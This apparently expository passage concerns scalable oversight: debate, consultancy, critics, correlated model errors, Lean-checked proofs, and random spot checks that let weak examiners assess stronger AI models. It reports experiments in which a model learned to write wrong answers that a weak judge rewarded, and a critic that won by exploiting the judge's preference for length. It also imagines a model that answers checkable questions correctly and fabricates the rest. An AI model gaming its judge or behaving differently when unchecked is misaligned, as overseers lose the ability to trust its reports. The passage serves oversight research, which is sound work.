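In consultancy, one model argues for an answer with no opponent, and a weaker judge can ask it questions. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a weak examiner questioning a strong model, but researchers have mostly used it as a baseline for debate. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the early experiments, both human and model judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

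Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. An opponent can then quote the passage that a lone consultant would leave out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects, and sometimes none, when the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters.

Letting the judge ask questions seems to have made little difference to accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found no significant effect, and that its own preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B showed none either. This is discouraging for an examiner who can only ask questions. But these judges were questioning a model that was making a case to them, and consistency checks prepared in advance might have done better.

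In a more recent test by Carro and colleagues, the judges were laypeople and the stronger model was Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the session. In the consultancy sessions, the model defended either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it over three rounds. Accuracy was 51.3% before these sessions and 48.8% after, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

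In the debates, two copies of the model defended opposite statements, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is a real improvement, but these judges also started lower than those in the comparison condition. With about 100 people in each condition, chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. If the two statements were equally likely beforehand, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

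The judges had some idea of when they were right. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, which it was in just over a quarter of cases. Groups that combined their members' verdicts after a debate did better, at 62.5%, or 65.3% if the vote took confidence into account.

Models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but none of the other four commercial models improved significantly when it judged from its own beliefs. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% without the debate to 47.5% after reading it.

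### When a critic helps

These debaters had to defend the answers they were assigned, but Elasky and colleagues let models choose their own positions. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer argued for the same answer without a critic, so it never had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

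The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the gap between the models was in ability. The table shows the percentage of problems each model could solve alone and how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, averages the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones.

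| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer | Solved by judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

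The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failed pairings, it was no better at this than a judge that saw only the answer. The critic was the stronger problem-solver in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough.

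Second, the judge had to check the criticism for itself, for example by working through the input that the critic said would make the code fail. In the successful pairings, judges that reached correct verdicts after a debate had nearly always done some checking. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one, because it had started summarising what the two sides said instead. In all five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds.

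Further argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening agreed with judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant didn't help on the programming tasks either, and made the smallest judge worse.

The researchers also replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B to make the judge as strong as the debaters. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge's score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The score with debate barely moved, from 83.3 to 83.7, so on these tasks a capable critic largely made up for a weaker judge.

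That depended on objections the judge could test. A programming error shows up on a particular input, and a wrong rule for a logic puzzle fails on a particular grid. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could also help judges assess proposals for scientific experiments, for example by pointing out a hidden assumption, but they haven't tested this.

### Models that settle the question between themselves

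If the judge is too weak to choose between two arguments, the models could try to resolve their disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models start from different answers, identify the point their disagreement depended on, and switch answers if the other's argument persuaded them. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither model could change its answer.

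The judge has less to do with this method because the models often reach agreement, and the judge then nearly always accepts their answer. The result therefore depends mainly on the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest but acknowledge that the two may agree on a wrong answer. An engineer who uses this method has to trust the models more than an engineer who judges a debate does, and has less protection if either model is deceptive.

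### A critic that wins by fooling the judge

Developers may also use a judge's verdicts to train the models. The judge's reliability then matters much more, because the models can learn to exploit any mistake it makes regularly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. The model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose during training while its accuracy fell.

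The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer. Both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

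The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but adding a round in which the first model replied to the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured verdicts on models that weren't being trained to win.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the answer was right, because the judge favoured long texts. The miss rate would then look excellent, but only because the judge was rejecting nearly every answer. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a difficult point. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless its training is restricted in some way.

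### What is left for the judge

For errors like the one about the octahedron, a second model can close almost all of the gap. A capable critic could have pointed to Euler's formula, and the judge would only have had to check the formula in a textbook and apply it.

The gap remains when only an expert can judge the critic's objection. If the two models disagree about whether two definitions of "smooth" in a proof are equivalent, the critic has found the right place to look, which may save a mathematician weeks, but a judge who isn't a mathematician can't tell which model is right. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' projection that debate would fall almost to chance when the gap is wide.

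Before relying on a critic, an engineer should test both the critic and the judge on problems with known answers, to see whether the critic is better at spotting errors and whether the judge uses its objections. The engineer should then ask the critic for an objection that can be checked, such as an input that makes a program fail or a load that a bridge could not carry, and check it before reading any reply to it.

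The critic may also find nothing to object to. That counts as a pass, and its value depends on how often this critic misses this model's errors. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented faults in right ones. If the critic learned the same falsehood as the model it is examining, it won't object, and the judge won't know there was anything to decide.

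## Adding checks from outside the model's own answers

An outside check tests an answer against something other than the model's own answers, such as a public record, an experiment or a program that checks proofs. A measurement can expose a falsehood that a critic would miss because the critic has learned the same falsehood as the examinee. When the answers are linked, a few outside checks can support many of them.

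Suppose a model gives the heights of ten stations on a mountain railway, starting at 400 metres and rising by 100 metres a station to 1,300. In separate sessions it gives the climb between each pair of neighbouring stations, and the climbs agree with the heights. The examiner can find only two of the heights in a survey, 600 metres for station 3 and 1,100 for station 8, and both match the model's answers.

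Either lookup would have exposed a set of heights that were all 50 metres too high. A model that had station 3 right but overstated every climb by a tenth would have put station 8 at 1,150 metres, so the second lookup rules that out. But if station 5 is really at 740 metres and not 800, the model has overstated the climb below it and understated the climb above it by the same amount. The total between stations 3 and 8 is still 500 metres, so neither lookup reveals the error. The lookups also wouldn't reveal an error that starts above station 8.

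Suppose that, before the lookups, the examiner gives a 60% chance to all ten heights being right, 20% to a shared error that makes all ten wrong, and 20% to a single wrong height, equally likely to be any of the ten. Two matches rule out the shared error. They would have caught a single wrong height only one time in five, so that possibility still has a 21% chance. The chance that all ten are right rises to 79%, and the chance that station 5 is right rises from 78% to 97%, although the examiner never looked it up. If the ten answers had been on unrelated subjects, two matches would have shown much less about the other eight, because a single error would be unlikely to affect them all. The linearity test is the ideal case, because enough verified values determine every other answer.

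This reasoning works only if the survey is independent of the model. If the model learned the heights from that survey, a match shows only that it reproduced them correctly, and a surveyor's mistake would go unnoticed.

### What the options cost

| Outside check | Main cost | What the examiner has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a consequence in a record | Finding a record, if one exists | The record is right and is not where the model got its answer |
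| Score a prediction later | Waiting | A false claim would probably have led to a different prediction |
| Run code or an experiment | Equipment and labour | The cases tried resemble the cases that matter |
| Ask a model with different training | Very little | The second model does not share the error |
| Have a computer check a proof | Writing the claim and proof in a formal language | The formal statement matches the claim |

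Predictions are useful to a weak examiner because the examiner may be able to check them later without expert knowledge. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be one, but on the day anyone in the street will know. A correct prediction is stronger evidence when a false theory would have been less likely to match it, and it is no evidence if any theory would have made it. If a model names the day of the year on which something will happen, and a false theory would get that day right only by luck, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the model's theory is true by up to 365.

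Repairs and treatments work the same way. Someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can still see that it runs again after the repair. Goldman adds that a treated system should recover faster than an untreated one, since many patients get better without help. He also points out that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

An engineer can't wait 40 years to find out whether a bridge lasts, but the model's account also implies how far the deck should sag under a lorry of known weight, which the engineer can measure in an afternoon. That measurement would catch an error like the doubled stiffness in the beam example, but it would not show whether cracks will grow after millions of lorries. Running a program on test inputs has the same limit, because it may fail on an input that nobody tried.

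### Asking a model with different training

A second model is the cheapest outside check, but it may have learned the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
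|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |

Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

The last column assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. Many questions contain a trap that would fool people too, so shared training may not explain all of the agreement. The agreement misleads an examiner whatever its cause.

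Given these figures, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the first model's true claims and gets wrong half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If it chose among three wrong options at random, it would confirm one false claim in six, and its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 5.4. If it chose the same wrong option as the first model 60% of the time, it would confirm 30% of the false claims, and the ratio would be 3. If it also got wrong every question that the first model got wrong, the ratio would be 1.5. Tan and colleagues' much lower figure for shared errors, 9.6%, came from a far larger second model and included the questions that the second model answered correctly.

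Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right on 60% of questions with ten options, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.38. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, κ is about 0.36. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.)

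Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble one another, but after allowing for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B.

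All these models are out of date, but the trend matters for the capability gap because a checker strong enough to follow the examinee is more likely to share its errors. A weaker checker has the opposite fault of rejecting true claims when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goldman works out when a second opinion is evidence at all. If expert X has asserted a claim and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

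P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

A second source's agreement supports the first source's answer only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. The second need not be fully independent of the first. A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so even a thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word. Coady's *When experts disagree* rejects the general principle that agreement between dependent experts adds nothing. With models, an examiner can often avoid this dispute by measuring both probabilities of agreement on questions with known answers. Disagreement is useful even without such a trial, since it shows the examiner which answers to check.

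### Proofs that a computer checks

When the claim is mathematical, the examiner may not need another opinion. People or models can write a statement and its proof in a language called Lean, precisely enough for a small program to check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The check works the same way no matter how much more capable the model is than the examiner.

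On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids give longer sums, which still differ only in their minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the theorem says that no method using additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an n-by-n grid in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of n.

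Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the number of steps in Anthropic's result as at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k × log n), if the logarithm is to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the two proofs seem to use similar techniques.

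张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. Another Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), puts Anthropic's Lean version at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. A weak examiner could not read either version but does not need to, because Lean checks the proof. Aaronson says Lean provides well beyond the certainty that a mathematical journal normally requires.

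Someone still has to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine an AI that should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts the proof because there are infinitely many primes, but the proof doesn't establish the original statement. In their subtler example, Lean code refers to the smallest whole number with some property. If no number has that property, the code silently uses zero, so a proof can succeed without showing that such a number exists.

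To check the Lean statement of VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to know that the method of calculation may reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition did not allow this, the theorem would cover fewer methods and be weaker than the one in the paper, and it would take a specialist to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem is far easier to check, because its statement is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that Claude proved it in Lean in 11 days, and that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

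The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Kevin Buzzard checked the proof, which runs to more than 13 million lines. A comparison program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions it accepts without proof. Researchers had recently found bugs in Lean that a model might exploit. Buzzard therefore also had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it found about 100.

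The check on axioms matters because anyone can add axioms to a Lean proof. Mintpath advertises *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but the proof assumes two extra axioms. Mintpath describes them as known results with published proofs. An examiner would have to check whether they are, and whether the Lean versions state them correctly.

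Developers can make this reading much shorter. For one set of OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points to a file that lists 12 main theorems, along with each theorem's location in the code and the axioms it uses. A specialist can therefore check 12 statements and let the computer check the 249 pages of argument.

The translation can take a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a simple calculation runs quickly. This is so obvious that the post's author had left it out of a published proof, but it is very complicated to write in Lean. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a result of the kind the post called difficult, so the work required may be falling fast.

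A proof may also pass a check without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, some with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, needed help from AI to read the paper that solved it. An outsider who trusts Lean and the formal statement can be surer of a theorem proved in Lean than a specialist who has only read the paper.

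Computers can check proofs about software too, but the examiner must make sure that the specification includes everything that matters. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Similarly, a proof about a bridge can show that the design follows from certain equations and an assumed stiffness of steel, but not that the steel on the site has that stiffness.

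### What a layman can learn about an expert

Most claims have no such proof, so the examiner must decide how far to trust the model itself. Goldman considers Plato's question of how a layperson can recognise a real doctor, and discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

A listener who can't judge an argument can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. A judge can do the same in debates between models, though Carro and colleagues' lay judges chose the true statement only 57.6% of the time. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery, but warns that a well-coached witness can produce them. A language model produces them on every subject, whether or not its answers are true, so they are useless for judging what it knows.

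Agreement from other models is better evidence that an answer is correct the more their errors differ from those of the model being examined. Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, so their agreement shows mainly that the model gives the answer consistently.

Credentials are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. A medical degree is good evidence about a doctor because people who pass the exams usually have the other skills doctors need. A model's nearest equivalent to a degree is its benchmark scores, but a model can excel at number theory and fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture.

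Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model's answers could also be biased by interests, because its training may have rewarded answers that pleased a judge, and its developer may profit from a particular answer. An examiner should therefore find out what the training rewarded, though this often depends on what the developer is willing to disclose.

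Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence, and track records are easier to collect for a model than for a person. Unlike a juror assessing an expert witness, an examiner can put 1,000 old questions to the exact version of the model that made the claim, in separate sessions, and score the replies against known answers.

### From answers that can be checked to answers that can't

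A model's track record includes only answers that someone could check. It supports a claim that nobody can check only if the model behaves the same way whether or not its answers can be checked, and there are two reasons it might not.

Questions with known answers may be easier for the model because the answers are often in its training text, whereas the examiner wants help with a question nobody has settled. A model might also learn to treat the two kinds of question differently. If it could tell that a public survey covered only stations 3 and 8, it could report those heights correctly and make up the rest.

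The best evidence that good behaviour carries over comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. They left the weaker models' mistakes in the labels uncorrected. They then selected test questions that the weaker model got wrong but the stronger one could answer after training on true labels. The stronger models trained on the faulty labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. They had mostly learned the task rather than their supervisors' errors, so their performance extended to questions that the supervisors could not have marked correctly.

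That result is encouraging but limited. The stronger models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they still failed on more than a quarter of these questions. They were also learning from fixed labels, so nothing rewarded them for finding what their supervisor would miss.

The strongest evidence on the other side is an experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in which training against a weaker judge did provide such a reward. An examiner who checked only what the judge could check would have thought the model was improving while its accuracy fell.

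The two results are compatible. A model's record is more likely to carry over to new questions when they resemble the old ones and when its training did not reward it for satisfying a weak checker. Neither experiment used a model that knew which of its answers an expert would later check, so neither shows how a capable and dishonest model would behave.

An examiner can rely less on this assumption by paying for some expensive checks. Suppose an engineer has 200 claims from a model about a bridge, and a specialist needs a day to check each one. The engineer draws 30 claims at random for the specialist, but only after the model has answered everything, so the model can't be careful with just the claims that will be checked. If all 30 are right, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the 200 are wrong. A thousand correct answers to textbook questions would not justify that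 conclusion, because they are not a random sample of the claims about the bridge.

This works for claims that are hard to check, but not for claims that no specialist can check. For those, the engineer can look for a consequence that somebody can measure, wait to see whether a prediction comes true, or ask for a proof that a computer can verify. If none of these is possible, the engineer has to assume that the model behaves the same way on these claims as on claims that people can check, and cannot test that assumption directly.
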